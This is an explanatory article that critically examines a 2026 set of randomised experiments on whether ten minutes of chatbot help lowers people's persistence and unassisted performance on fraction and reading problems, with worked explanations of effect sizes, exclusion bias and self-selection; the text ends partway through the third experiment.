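# Does ten minutes of AI help reduce people's motivation? The 2026 study and the evidence around it

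## What was reported in October 2026, and the ideas needed to judge it

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on how people work after they lose an AI assistant. The researchers recruited 1,222 people in the United States online and gave a little over half of them a chatbot for about ten minutes of fraction problems or reading questions. They then took the chatbot away and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. In all three experiments, people who had used the chatbot solved fewer of these problems than people who had worked alone from the start. They also skipped more of them, although in the largest experiment the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers concluded that even brief help from AI can leave people less able to work alone and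 quicker to give up.

Grace Liu, the first author, is a doctoral student in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Brian Christian works at UC Berkeley, Tsvetomira Dumbalska at Oxford, Michiel Bakker at MIT, and Rachit Dubey at UCLA.

The paper appeared on 6 April 2026 as a preprint, a version made public before peer review. The Conference on Language Modeling, a yearly meeting for research on the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reviewed it. The conference's general chair, Yoav Artzi (2026), in *COLM 2026*, had announced a deadline of 31 March for papers, decisions on 8 July and a meeting in San Francisco from 6 to 9 October. Some of the press covered the preprint before the conference, including Fast Company on 11 May. A second wave of stories followed the conference, including Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* on 26 October. The news that month was that the paper had passed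 review and reached a conference, though the experiments were at least half a year old.

### Four things "lazier" can mean

A day after its news story, Live Science ran a reader poll titled *Is AI making you lazier?* "Lazier" can mean several things. For example, a student who has done a term's algebra homework with a chatbot may get fewer answers right in an exam without it, which is a matter of unassisted performance. She may give up on a hard question after one minute when she would once have spent ten, which is a loss of persistence. Persistence means continuing to work on a task when it is difficult, and an observer can measure it directly. She may also find algebra duller than she used to, which is a loss of intrinsic motivation. Psychologists use that term for interest in a task and enjoyment of it for its own sake, and they usually measure it with a questionnaire. Or she may have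 made little effort while using the chatbot, copying answers without checking them, which is a matter of effort while the AI is present.

A person can easily have one of these without another. A bored student can work through an exam because she cares about the grade, and a student who loves algebra can fail it because he hasn't practiced enough.

Liu and colleagues measured unassisted performance by the solve rate, the share of problems a participant answered correctly, and persistence by the skip rate, the share a participant skipped. The measures overlap because a skipped problem counts as wrong. Someone who solves two of the three final problems has a solve rate of 0.67 whether they skip the third or get it wrong after working on it for five minutes. Any fall in the solve rate may therefore be partly due to people not trying. *Persistence Study Results*, a community project that uses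 the Liu study's public materials, addresses this by also reporting accuracy on only the problems people answered.

Participants in the Liu study were not asked how motivated they felt. Apart from the problems themselves, the authors report giving them only an attention check and, in the second experiment, a multiple-choice question about how they had used the AI. The authors nonetheless describe skipping as "a clear measure of motivation and persistence, independent of ability". Dubey went further in a remark to Futurism, quoted in Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains*, saying that people are "not willing to try without AI". That is a lot to infer from a skipped problem, which shows only that the person stopped working on it. They may have been bored, annoyed at losing the assistant, or unable to remember how to divide fractions.

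Other researchers have asked people directly about their feelings. Fortune (2025) reported on four experiments in which people described less intrinsic motivation and more boredom when they moved from a task with ChatGPT to one without it. Effort while using AI is a separate subject. A paper on generative AI at work, quoted by Vice, concluded that critical-thinking effort "shifts from information gathering to information verification". This changes the kind of work people do, but it may or may not reduce their effort.

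### Offloading, and difficulty that helps

The Liu study belongs to a line of research on cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to reduce one's own mental work. A shopping list, for example, helps a shopper buy the right things without having to remember them. But a shopper who leaves the list at home may recall less than one who never wrote a list and rehearsed the items on the way. Earlier experiments that Liu and colleagues cite suggest that people likewise do better with an aid but risk doing worse if they then lose it. Whether that makes the aid a bad choice depends on whether they will ever have to manage without it.

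Chatbots let people offload more kinds of work. A calculator does the arithmetic, but the user still has to decide what to calculate. A chatbot can take over the whole problem, including deciding how to start.

Avoiding difficulty during practice often means learning less. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for difficulties that slow practice but improve later ability. Someone learning Spanish vocabulary can reread a list of words with their translations, or cover the translations and try to recall them. Rereading feels easier and produces fewer mistakes that evening, but a week later the person who covered the translations will usually remember more. Liu told Live Science that she was concerned about losing "the productive struggle that builds skill over time". The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, in *Is AI Making Us Lazy?*, compares avoiding this strain to riding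 an electric scooter on the marches at a military boot camp. The recruit finishes the march easily but misses the conditioning it was meant to provide.

Difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it. A beginner given a page of Spanish with no translation learns very little. People also avoid useful difficulty even when they recognise it. Knowledge at Wharton described an experiment on learning a game in which students told interviewers they knew too much AI help would hurt their learning, but still asked for it when they reached a hard position.

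From both ideas, we would expect people to perform worse on their own after AI help, but neither gives an obvious reason why they would quit sooner. To explain this, Liu and colleagues also hypothesize that AI "conditions people to expect immediate answers", so that ordinary slow work starts to feel like too much.

### The design the three experiments share

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They offered a flat fee for about 13 to 15 minutes of work, $2.60 in the first experiment and $3.40 in the other two. At the start, they told participants that the study was about "how different learning interventions can improve learning outcomes" and that payment did not depend on the number of correct answers. They then randomly assigned each person to the AI group or to the control group, which never had the study's AI assistant.

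The main part of each session was a learning phase, with twelve fraction problems in the first experiment, eleven in the second, and five reading questions in the third. The AI group had a chat panel beside each problem. The instructions called it ChatGPT, and it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given the model every problem and its solution beforehand, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They also encouraged people to use the assistant, and in the second and third experiments the instructions invited participants to ask for "hints, answers, or solutions". The control group worked through the same problems without the assistant and was asked not to use AI or Google.

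Then the panel disappeared and the test phase began, with three more problems that were identical for both groups. Liu and colleagues write that they removed the assistant "without warning". The AI group did not know when they would lose it, but they had read at the start that ChatGPT would not be available for some problems.

Every problem had a skip button. Participants received a fixed fee, so skipping didn't reduce their pay, and it brought the end of the session closer. Wrong guesses weren't penalized either, which is why the authors treat a skip as a deliberate decision not to engage. The low stakes probably make the skip rate sensitive to small changes in willingness to try. They also make the test phase quite unlike an exam or a job, where giving up has consequences.

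### Why the random draw matters

A survey would have been much cheaper. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* mentions the kind of result surveys produce. Researchers at the Swiss Business School found that people who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. But people who dislike hard thinking may use chatbots more often to begin with, which would produce the same correlation even if chatbots didn't change anyone.

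Random assignment removes that explanation. When chance decides who gets the AI, diligent people, impatient people, and people who are good or bad at fractions are split roughly equally between the groups. The same holds for traits nobody thought to measure. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance can explain, the cause has to be something the researchers did differently to them.

That "something" has three parts, though. The AI group had help, read an invitation to rely on it, and then lost it, and comparing two groups cannot show which of these caused the difference. The reasoning also holds only if the groups stay intact. If researchers drop participants after random assignment, and doing so removes more people, or different kinds of people, from one group, the groups can differ for reasons unrelated to the AI. This problem is called exclusion after randomisation, and it is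 a concern here because Liu and colleagues analysed 1,060 of their 1,222 recruits.

### How to read the numbers

An invented example can illustrate all the statistics in the study. Suppose 200 people practise spelling, and 100 of them, chosen at random, use a spellchecker. Everyone then takes a test without it, marked out of 100. The mean (average) score is 60 in the spellchecker group and 70 in the other group. The standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group's mean, is 25 in both groups.

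Cohen's d is the difference between the means divided by that spread:

d = (60 − 70) / 25 = −0.4

The minus sign means that the spellchecker group did worse. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so this effect is between small and medium. If scores are bell-shaped and you pick one person at random from each group, the spellchecker user will have the lower score about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Most of the variation between people has nothing to do with the spellchecker.

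A different 200 people would have produced a somewhat different gap, and the 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. In the example, it runs from about 3 points to about 17. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Liu and colleagues report their intervals for d, and in the example that interval would be −0.68 to −0.12. That range excludes zero, so the data fit poorly with the spellchecker having no effect. They fit about equally well with a very small effect and a fairly large one.

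The P value is how often chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more, in either direction, if the spellchecker made no difference. Here that is about 5 times in 1,000, or P = 0.005. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05. P is not the probability that the finding is false, and it does not measure how big the effect is.

If the experiment had only 25 people in each group, with the same means and spread, Cohen's d would still be −0.4. But the interval would stretch from 4 points in the spellchecker's favour to 24 points against it, and P would rise to about 0.16. The spellchecker would have the same effect, but the experiment would be too small to detect it. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect, particularly when the interval is wide.

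A group's mean skip rate doesn't show how many people skipped problems or how many each person skipped. With three test problems, one person's skip rate can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A group mean of 0.10 could come from one person in ten giving up on the task and skipping all three problems, or from three people in ten skipping one hard problem and carrying on.

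## Experiment 1: fraction problems, and a flaw in who was excluded

Liu and colleagues recruited 354 people for their first experiment and randomly assigned 191 to the AI group and 163 to the control group. Both groups worked through the same twelve fraction calculations in the same order, from easy to hard. Problems 1 to 4 take one step, problems 5 to 8 take two, and problems 9 to 12 take three. Here are three of them, followed by the three test problems:

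| Stage | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, problem 1 | 3/5 + 1/4 | 17/20 |
| Learning, problem 5 | (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 | 11/20 |
| Learning, problem 11 | ((2/3 + 1/4) × 6/7) ÷ 3/5 | 55/42 |
| Test, problem 1 | (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5 | 11/20 |
| Test, problem 2 | (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4) | 11/48 |
| Test, problem 3 | 3/4 ÷ 1/2 | 3/2 |

Participants had to enter a fraction or a mixed number, so someone who got 0.55 from a calculator still had to convert it to 11/20. The instructions didn't mention calculators.

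A greeting in the AI group's chat panel told participants that the assistant could already see the problem, so they didn't need to type it in. The control group had no panel, so only the AI group saw a panel disappear before the test. In the later experiments, the researchers removed this imbalance by giving the control group a panel of tips that also disappeared.

Much of the test repeats material from the learning phase. Its first problem is identical to learning problem 5. The sum 2/3 + 1/4 appears in learning problems 5 and 11 and in the first two test problems, and the test also reuses the subtraction 3/4 − 1/2 from learning problem 10. Control participants who did the work had therefore already practised most of the test, while people who copied the assistant's answers had not. That could lower the AI group's solve rate even if everyone tried equally hard. It would be a real harm from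 using AI, but to learning rather than motivation.

### The results

People who had used the AI solved an average of 57% of the three test problems (about 1.7), and the controls solved 74% (about 2.2). The difference has a Cohen's d of −0.45, close to the conventional "medium" size. Based on the group sizes, the 95% confidence interval for d is about −0.68 to −0.22.

The AI group also skipped more problems, with a skip rate of 0.20 against 0.11, or roughly one extra skipped problem for every four people. The effect size (d) is 0.27, with an interval from about 0.04 to 0.50, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no difference to a medium one.

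Skipping explains only part of the difference in solve rates. If the AI group skipped 20% of the problems and solved 57%, it correctly answered about 71% of those it attempted. The same calculation gives 83% for the controls. So the AI group was also about 12 percentage points less accurate on the problems it attempted.

All of these figures describe 305 people, however, and the researchers had recruited 354.

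### The 49 people the researchers dropped

Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check, which asked people to click a particular number on a scale, or who solved fewer than three of the twelve learning problems. Such rules are common in online studies, where some people click through without reading, just to collect the fee. Three out of twelve looks easy to reach, since the first four problems take only one step each.

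But the AI group had the assistant during the learning phase. A man who has forgotten how to add fractions would solve only one or two problems in the control group, and the researchers would drop him. In the AI group, he would copy twelve correct answers and stay in the study. Without the assistant, he would then get the three test problems wrong or skip them. His score would lower the AI group's average because the assistant had kept him in the data, even though it hadn't changed his ability or how hard he tried.

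The counts suggest this happened a lot. The control group fell from 163 people to 120, a loss of 26%, while the AI group fell from 191 to 185, a loss of 3%.

The rule selects for willingness to work as well as skill, and willingness matters more for the question of motivation. Suppose a participant knows fractions well but wants her $2.60 fee for as little work as possible. In the control group, she presses "skip" twelve times and the researchers drop her. In the AI group, she can ask the assistant for the answers, pass the threshold with hardly any effort, and then skip all three test problems once the assistant is gone. About 19 people like her among the 185 would produce the entire difference in skip rates.

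Statisticians have warned for decades against this kind of exclusion, in which researchers select people by something the treatment could have changed. The political scientists Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the problem with an imaginary civics course meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose a researcher compares students who took the course with students who didn't, but includes only those who report little interest in politics afterward. The students who took the course are uninterested despite it, while the others include many whom the course would have interested. The second group may well vote more, which would make the course appear to have reduced turnout.

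The mistake is also common among experienced researchers. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. In 35 of them, the researchers had adjusted for something measured after the treatment or used it to choose whom to analyse. About a quarter of the 75 had dropped people or analysed subsets on that basis.

Such exclusions can bias a result in either direction. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, repeated a survey experiment on American attitudes to using nuclear weapons. The original researchers had dropped everyone who misremembered the article they had just read. When Aronow and colleagues included such people, the evidence for the original conclusion was stronger. In the fraction experiment, the direction of the bias is much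 easier to predict. An assistant that gives correct answers can help a weak solver past the threshold, and it is hard to see how it could keep a strong one below it. So the exclusions almost certainly made the AI group look worse than it should have.

### Is the loss large enough to matter?

The What Works Clearinghouse, a US Education Department programme that rates research on teaching, sets numerical limits for this based on the share of all participants a study loses and the difference in losses between groups. Its *Standards Brief for Attrition* gives the example of a trial that loses 20% of one group and 10% of the other. That is 15% overall with a gap of 10 percentage points, which fails the stricter of the Clearinghouse's two standards.

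Experiment 1 lost 14% of its participants overall, and the loss rates differed between groups by 23 percentage points. At that overall rate, the What Works Clearinghouse's *Standards Handbook, Version 4.0* (2017) allows a difference of at most 6.0 points under cautious assumptions and 10.8 under optimistic ones.

Those limits are meant for ordinary losses, such as pupils who move away. But if researchers exclude people based on a measure that the treatment may have affected, the handbook classes the trial as "compromised". A compromised trial can still receive a lower rating if the researchers show that the remaining groups were similar before the treatment began. The researchers in Experiment 1 could not show this because they did not test fraction skill before the learning phase.

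### How much of the gap the exclusions could explain

The published counts and averages alone allow a rough calculation, which is not in the paper and depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same share of people who would fail the screening without help. That share was 26% in the control group, which would be about 50 of the 191 people in the AI group. The researchers dropped six, leaving about 44 people in the final AI group of 185 who were similar to those removed from the control group. The other 141 should resemble the 120 remaining controls.

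Now suppose that the AI had no effect on anyone. The 141 would then solve 74% of the test problems, as the controls did. Call the solve rate of the 44 weak solvers r. The AI group would still fall behind the controls by

gap = (44 / 185) × (0.74 − r)

The observed gap is 0.17. How much of it the formula can produce depends on r:

| Solve rate of the 44 weak solvers (r) | Gap with no AI effect at all | Share of the observed gap |
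|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.17 | all of it |
| 17% | 0.14 | 80% |
| 30% | 0.10 | 62% |
| 50% | 0.06 | 34% |

The exclusions would explain the whole result if the weak solvers got almost nothing right, and a little under two thirds of it if they solved 30% of the problems.

Rows with r between 3% and 30% all seem possible, with the lower half of that range more likely. People who failed the threshold had solved at most two of the twelve learning problems, or 17%, and two of the three test problems need more than one step, so there is little reason to expect a big improvement. But the last test problem, 3/4 ÷ 1/2, takes only one step, and someone who remembers to flip the second fraction can solve it quickly. Some people may also have failed the threshold because they skipped problems rather than because they lacked skill. The test scores of the 43 controls whom the researchers dropped would be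 a much better guide than these guesses.

The exclusions could also explain the whole difference in skip rates, if the 44 weak solvers skipped about half of their test problems. That seems plausible for people who can't do fractions, lose nothing by skipping and get paid either way. But if they skipped only a quarter, the exclusions would explain a bit more than a third of the difference.

Three of the assumptions deserve some suspicion:

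- The random draw may not have split the weak solvers evenly. The number in the final AI group could easily be anywhere from about 27 to 62, and the share of the gap that the exclusions explain would change in proportion.
- The calculation treats the weak solvers' low scores as something they brought with them. If using the AI made them do worse than they would otherwise have done, part of what the table puts down to the exclusions is a real effect.
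- Conversely, some of them may have learned from the assistant's explanations. They would then have done better on the test than the controls whom the researchers dropped, and the exclusions would explain less.

The calculation shows only that the exclusions could have produced the result, not that they did. Even in the 30% case, AI help could have had some effect. The 141 people who resemble the controls would have solved about 65% of the test problems, 9 points below the controls, and that gap is about half of the published difference.

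### "Entirely useless"?

The harshest public criticism came from the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, who writes a newsletter as Health Nerd. *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?* (Health Nerd, 2026) gives the losses as 25% and 3%, and concludes that the exclusions "made the first experiment entirely useless". He also objects that controls may have been secretly using ChatGPT, among other things, but only the objection about exclusions is specific to Experiment 1.

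Health Nerd wrongly describes the screening as a pretest of three questions. The rule in the October version of the paper is a threshold on the twelve learning problems. His objection still holds, because the AI group also had the assistant for those problems.

It is fair to call the published comparison "useless". Nobody can tell from 0.57 against 0.74, or from the difference in skip rates, whether AI did any harm. The small P values don't help, because they measure only how easily chance could produce such differences, and the problem here is bias from the exclusion rule. Recruiting ten times as many people under the same rule would have produced the same bias with a narrower confidence interval.

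The data may still allow an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect. Aronow and colleagues point out that researchers can get one by keeping everyone in the group they were assigned to. If the 49 dropped participants finished the test, they can be put back into the analysis. This would give up the attempt to study only capable and attentive people, but the two groups would differ only by chance and by the treatment.

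The result might be weak once the dropped people are included. If they solved 30% of the test problems, the control group would average about 62% and the AI group about 56%. With groups of this size and a similar spread of scores, the 95% interval for that 6-point gap would run from roughly 2 points in the AI group's favour to 14 points against it. If the dropped people solved only 3%, there would be no gap.

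Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the October version, at the end of the experiment's results. They are less direct on the project's website, where they present the first experiment as showing that AI "impairs" performance and persistence, with no warning beside the numbers. They mention the problem there only in the summary of the second experiment, as "potential skill-level confounds from Experiment 1", meaning that the two groups may have differed in skill to begin with.

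To fix this, they ran a larger experiment in which everyone took a short test before anyone had the assistant. Excluding people based on this test does not bias the comparison, because no one had the assistant's help in passing it.

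## Experiment 2: a larger repeat with a test beforehand

For their second experiment, Liu and colleagues recruited 667 people, nearly twice as many as for the first, and assigned 349 to the AI group and 318 to the control group. The subject was again fractions, and the three test problems were the same. The two main changes were that everyone took a short pretest before the AI group got its assistant, and that the control group now had a side panel too, which also disappeared before the test phase.

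### The pretest and the panel

The pretest had three one-step problems: 3/5 + 1/4, 2/3 × 1/2 and 1/2 ÷ 1/4. The instructions called it "a practice round" for getting used to the website. After each problem, participants saw a worked solution. They finished the pretest before reading whether they would have ChatGPT or work alone.

The control group had a panel titled "How to Solve Fractions", which repeated the three worked solutions and stayed on screen through all eleven learning problems. Both groups now lost a panel just before the test, so the interruption alone could no longer explain a difference between them.

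The researchers point out that the panel gave the controls no new information, because the AI group had seen the same solutions during the pretest. But a worked example is more useful while you are stuck than ten minutes earlier. A control participant who forgot how to divide fractions could look up the rule and apply it, which is a good way to practise. So Experiment 2 compares AI help with fairly well-supported practice. People given only a page of fractions might have done worse than these controls.

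The two groups also received different instructions. The control group read that the researchers "highly encourage" them to use paper and pen and to take their time. The researchers encouraged the AI group to use the AI, but didn't mention paper or taking time. Some of the difference at the end could come from the researchers asking only the control group to work carefully.

As in Experiment 1, the test had the weakness of repeating material from the learning phase, which gave an advantage to people who had worked it out themselves.

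### Why a score from beforehand is safe to use

Liu and colleagues again dropped people who scored too low, but this time they used the pretest score. Someone who has forgotten how to add fractions, or who skips everything from the start, does badly on the pretest whichever group he is in, so the researchers drop him.

A cutoff on a pretest score therefore removes the same kinds of people from both groups, apart from differences due to chance. The result then applies only to people who can do some fractions, but the cutoff doesn't bias the comparison. Yelland, Sullivan and colleagues (2015) give similar advice for medical trials in *Applying the intention-to-treat principle in practice*. They generally want researchers to keep everyone they randomised, but they accept some exclusions, such as those made by an independent panel that doesn't know who got which treatment and judges every participant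 on their condition before randomisation. A computer that applies one cutoff to everyone's pretest score works in much the same way, provided the researchers choose the cutoff before they see the results.

The timing of attention checks also matters. Montgomery and colleagues recommend giving them before random assignment, because a treatment can change how much attention people pay, even when the check is unrelated to the treatment. Someone who has spent ten minutes copying answers may read the next instruction less carefully than someone who has been doing sums.

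The repair seems to have worked, since the exclusion rates were similar in the two groups. The researchers dropped 41 people from each, which was 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the controls. In Experiment 1, the rates had been 3% and 26%. The analysis covers the remaining 585 people, 308 in the AI group and 277 controls.

### A smaller gap, and no clear difference in skipping

| Measure | AI group | Control group | Cohen's d | 95% interval for d (approximate) |
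|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate, Experiment 1 | 0.57 | 0.74 | −0.45 | −0.68 to −0.22 |
| Solve rate, Experiment 2 | 0.71 | 0.77 | −0.20 | −0.36 to −0.04 |
| Skip rate, Experiment 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.04 to 0.50 |
| Skip rate, Experiment 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.26 |

People who had used the AI still solved fewer test problems. The difference is statistically significant (P = 0.019) but small by the usual convention. Each person had three problems, so the gap amounts to one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 11 percentage points.

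This experiment was the largest of the three and the better controlled of the two on fractions, but it did not show that people give up more readily after using AI. The difference in skip rate, the measure of persistence, was not statistically significant (P = 0.239).

Experiment 2 did not rule out an effect on skipping. The estimate is in the same direction as in Experiment 1, with about one extra skipped problem for every eleven people, and the interval includes effects up to or slightly above the size conventionally called "small". But if the true effect were as large as the 0.27 in Experiment 1, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result about nine times in ten. If the true effect is 0.10, it would do so only about one time in four, and researchers would need roughly 3,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it.

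The gap in solve rates fell from 17 points to 6. We would expect a drop like this if the exclusion rule had produced much of the gap in Experiment 1, but it isn't proof. The learning problems, the instructions and the panel also changed, and chance alone would produce a change in d this large, in either direction, about 8 times in 100.

Skipping accounts for about half of the remaining gap in solve rates. The AI group left 29% of the test problems unsolved, skipping 10% and getting 19% wrong. The control group skipped 7% and got 16% wrong, so both differences are small.

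### The check on people with perfect pretests

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues repeat the comparison with only the people who solved all three pretest problems. Among them, the AI group solved 78% of the test problems and the controls solved 85% (P = 0.03). The skip rates again did not differ significantly, at 0.07 for the AI group and 0.05 for the controls (P = 0.47).

This comparison is fair because it also selects people by how they scored before the treatment. A much stricter cutoff gives nearly the same gap, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the particular cutoff the researchers chose. The comparison also deals with a small chance imbalance between the groups. About 41% of the people assigned to the AI group had perfect pretests, compared with about 46% of the controls, so the AI group may have been slightly weaker from the start.

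That imbalance can't explain much of the six-point gap. The published averages imply that controls with perfect pretests solved about 85% of the test problems, while those with imperfect pretests solved about 68%. A difference of five or six percentage points in the share of participants with perfect pretests would account for only about one point of the gap.

The head counts in this appendix do not add up. Liu and colleagues report excluding 207 of the 349 people in the AI group, which leaves 142, but they print 143. They also report excluding 173 of the 318 controls, which leaves 145, but they print 140. These are probably copying errors, but a P value of 0.03 is close enough to the significance threshold that five missing controls could matter. Anyone who reanalyses the data should check which counts are right.

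### People who asked for answers did worst

The researchers also asked people in the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant. In the table below, the solve rate for people who wanted direct answers is an estimate from the averages for the other groups and the whole AI group.

| How people described their use | Share of AI group | People (approximate) | Test solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 61% | 188 | about 0.65 |
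| Hints or clarification | 27% | 83 | about the same as controls |
| Did not use it | 12% | 37 | 0.89 |
| Controls (no assistant) | – | 277 | 0.77 |

The people who asked the AI for direct answers also skipped the most problems. The controls skipped 7%. If the rest of the AI group skipped about as often, the direct-answer users would have skipped about 12%. The difference between the direct-answer users and the controls fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.051). According to The Decoder, Liu and colleagues suggest that differences in how people used the AI may explain why the AI group as a whole did not skip significantly more than the controls.

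Liu and colleagues vary in how strongly they interpret the breakdown in the table. They write that it shows "how reliance on AI negatively impacts persistence and independent performance", but in their discussion of limitations they say only that the pattern among hint users "tentatively suggests" an idea worth pursuing. Readers could easily take the table as advice that asking for hints is safe. Cramer (2026), in *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, concluded from the breakdown that "not all forms of AI usage are harmful" and that the problem is total reliance.

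The more cautious wording is right because the experiment assigned the assistant at random but let participants choose how to use it. Someone who finds fractions hard, or doesn't much care about them, has more reason to type "answer?" than someone who finds them easy, and would probably have done worse on the test even without the assistant.

### What happens when people sort themselves

An example from medicine shows how large such differences can be. In the 1960s, the Coronary Drug Project enrolled men who had survived a heart attack and gave some of them placebo pills. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) reports that, among the 2,787 men in the placebo group, five-year survival was about 11 percentage points higher for those who took at least 80% of their pills than for those who took fewer.

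The pills could hardly have saved anyone. Men who take their pills faithfully tend to differ from men who don't, for instance in how ill they are and how well they look after themselves. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, calls the resulting error "healthy adherers bias".

Murray and Hernán also found that researchers can remove most of such a gap if they know enough about the participants. In their earlier reanalysis, adjusting for the men's characteristics reduced the difference from 10.9 points to 2.5, and in the 2018 analysis most estimates were close to zero. But they had 39 measurements of each man at the start, including blood pressure, smoking and heart tracings, and updated most of them every four months, whereas Liu and colleagues had only scores on three easy fraction problems.

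The main argument for reading the breakdown as cause and effect is that direct-answer users, hint users and non-users had done about equally well on the pretest and skipped about equally often. The Decoder concluded, "Baseline ability and motivation were comparable."

Three easy problems can't establish that. Scores range only from 0 to 3, and someone who is fluent in fractions can get the same perfect score as someone who barely remembers the rules. Even controls with perfect pretest scores failed to solve 15% of the test problems, so people with the same score differed in ways that affected their later results. The pretest is an even weaker measure of motivation, because most people will attempt three quick problems at the start of a study, including people who will be bored fifteen minutes later.

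The lack of a clear difference between the groups does not mean that they were equal. Montgomery and colleagues warn against taking a nonsignificant test for imbalance as proof that groups are balanced. There were only about 37 non-users, so their average pretest score could have differed from the others' by several percentage points without the difference being statistically significant.

The non-users are the best evidence that the pretest missed something. They solved 89% of the test problems, while the controls, who had no assistant but did have worked examples to help them practise, solved 77%. With these numbers, a 12-point difference is unlikely to be chance, and it is hard to see how ignoring a chatbot could make someone better at fractions than not having one. The most likely explanation is that the non-users were more skilled or more determined to begin with. If the pretest missed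 that difference, it could also have missed a difference between people who wanted answers and people who wanted hints.

The direct-answer users also did worse on the test than on their own pretest, while the other groups held steady or improved. Comparing people with themselves would give stronger evidence if the two tests were equally hard, but the pretest problems took one step each and two of the three test problems took more. Someone with a weak grasp of fractions could do well on the pretest and then fall behind on the harder problems, with or without using an assistant in between.

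There is also some doubt about the groups themselves, since they rely on people's own descriptions of how they used the AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an indirect reason for caution. One set of people predicted they would use AI for 33% of various simple tasks, while another set actually used it for 47%. The difference was especially large for trivial questions such as 27 + 56. People may be more accurate about what they did a few minutes ago than about what they will do. But someone who asked for six answers and five hints would still have to choose one category, and might choose the more flattering one.

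### Two explanations that fit the same numbers

Researchers can learn something about the people who used the AI without comparing self-chosen groups. Montgomery and colleagues describe the method, which uses the random assignment itself. About 12% of the AI group ignored the assistant. Because chance formed the groups, about 12% of the controls would presumably have ignored it too, if they had been offered it. Suppose that merely having the assistant on the screen made no difference to such people. Then the whole six-point gap must come from the other 88%, and the average effect on people who used the AI is

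0.06 / 0.88 ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points. This estimate doesn't depend on why people chose to use the assistant. But it can't show how the harm divides between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints. At least two very different accounts fit the published averages:

| | If only direct answers do harm | If answers and hints do equal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer users, had they never had AI | 0.75 | 0.72 |
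| Direct-answer users, as observed | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Hint users, had they never had AI | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Hint users, as observed | 0.77 | 0.77 |

In the first account, asking for answers lowers people's solve rate by 10 points and asking for hints has no effect. In the second, both lower it by 7 points, and the hint users match the controls only because they were already better at fractions. The hint users would then have had a solve rate of 0.84 without AI, a little below the non-users, which is plausible for people who wanted some help but not the whole answer.

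The similar pretest scores somewhat support the first account. So does the research on desirable difficulties, since someone who gets a hint still has to do some of the work. But this experiment doesn't establish that students can safely use a chatbot for hints. Testing that requires randomly assigning people to get answers or hints, and other teams have run such trials.

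## Experiment 3: reading comprehension, and the three results combined

The two fraction experiments do not settle whether using AI reduces persistence. In Experiment 1, people skipped more problems after using AI, but the exclusion rule was flawed. Experiment 2 was a fairer comparison and showed no clear difference in skipping. Liu and colleagues used reading comprehension for their third experiment. They recruited 201 people, fewer than a third as many as for Experiment 2, and randomly assigned 104 to the AI group and 97 to the control group.

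### The reading task

Every problem had two short texts on the same topic and a question with four possible answers. The researchers took them from free practice material for the SAT, a college entrance exam in the United States. In one test problem, the first text describes an analyst who modelled the first year of a new bus lane and predicted slower trips for most commuters. In the second, two economists have several years of data from other cities, where trips became more reliable once drivers and bus agencies had adapted. The participant has to choose how the economists would respond to the analyst. (They would encourage her to check whether the delays last.)

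Participants answered one pretest question without help, then five questions in the learning phase and three in the test phase. The control group again had a side panel that disappeared before the test, this time with general tips such as reading the question first and eliminating wrong answers. Only the controls saw these tips, whereas in Experiment 2 both groups had already seen the panel's contents. The controls could keep using the tips after the panel disappeared, which could explain a little of the difference between the groups, although the advice is basic. As before, the researchers encouraged only the controls to take their time.

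Experiment 3 avoids one weakness of the fraction tests, because no test question repeats a question from the learning phase. The controls may still have got better at the format. Two of the learning problems, one about asteroids and one about crows and ravens, have nearly the same structure and the same right answer. But practising the format is much less direct practice for the test than working out 2/3 + 1/4 in the learning phase and then seeing it again in the test.

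People can give up on a multiple-choice question without pressing "skip" by clicking any option to get to the next page. Liu and colleagues therefore counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. The rule is sensible but identifies only the fastest guesses. The two texts about bus lanes total about 200 words, which most people need more than half a minute to read, but someone who picked an option after ten seconds still counts as having tried.

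### Fewer right answers and more skipping

The researchers dropped 33 people who failed an attention check or got the pretest question wrong, which left 85 in the AI group and 83 controls. The AI group solved 76% of the test problems and the controls solved 89% (d = −0.42, 95% interval −0.73 to −0.11, P = 0.007). The AI group skipped 8% of the problems and the controls skipped 1% (d = 0.42, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.72, P = 0.008). Both differences are statistically significant.

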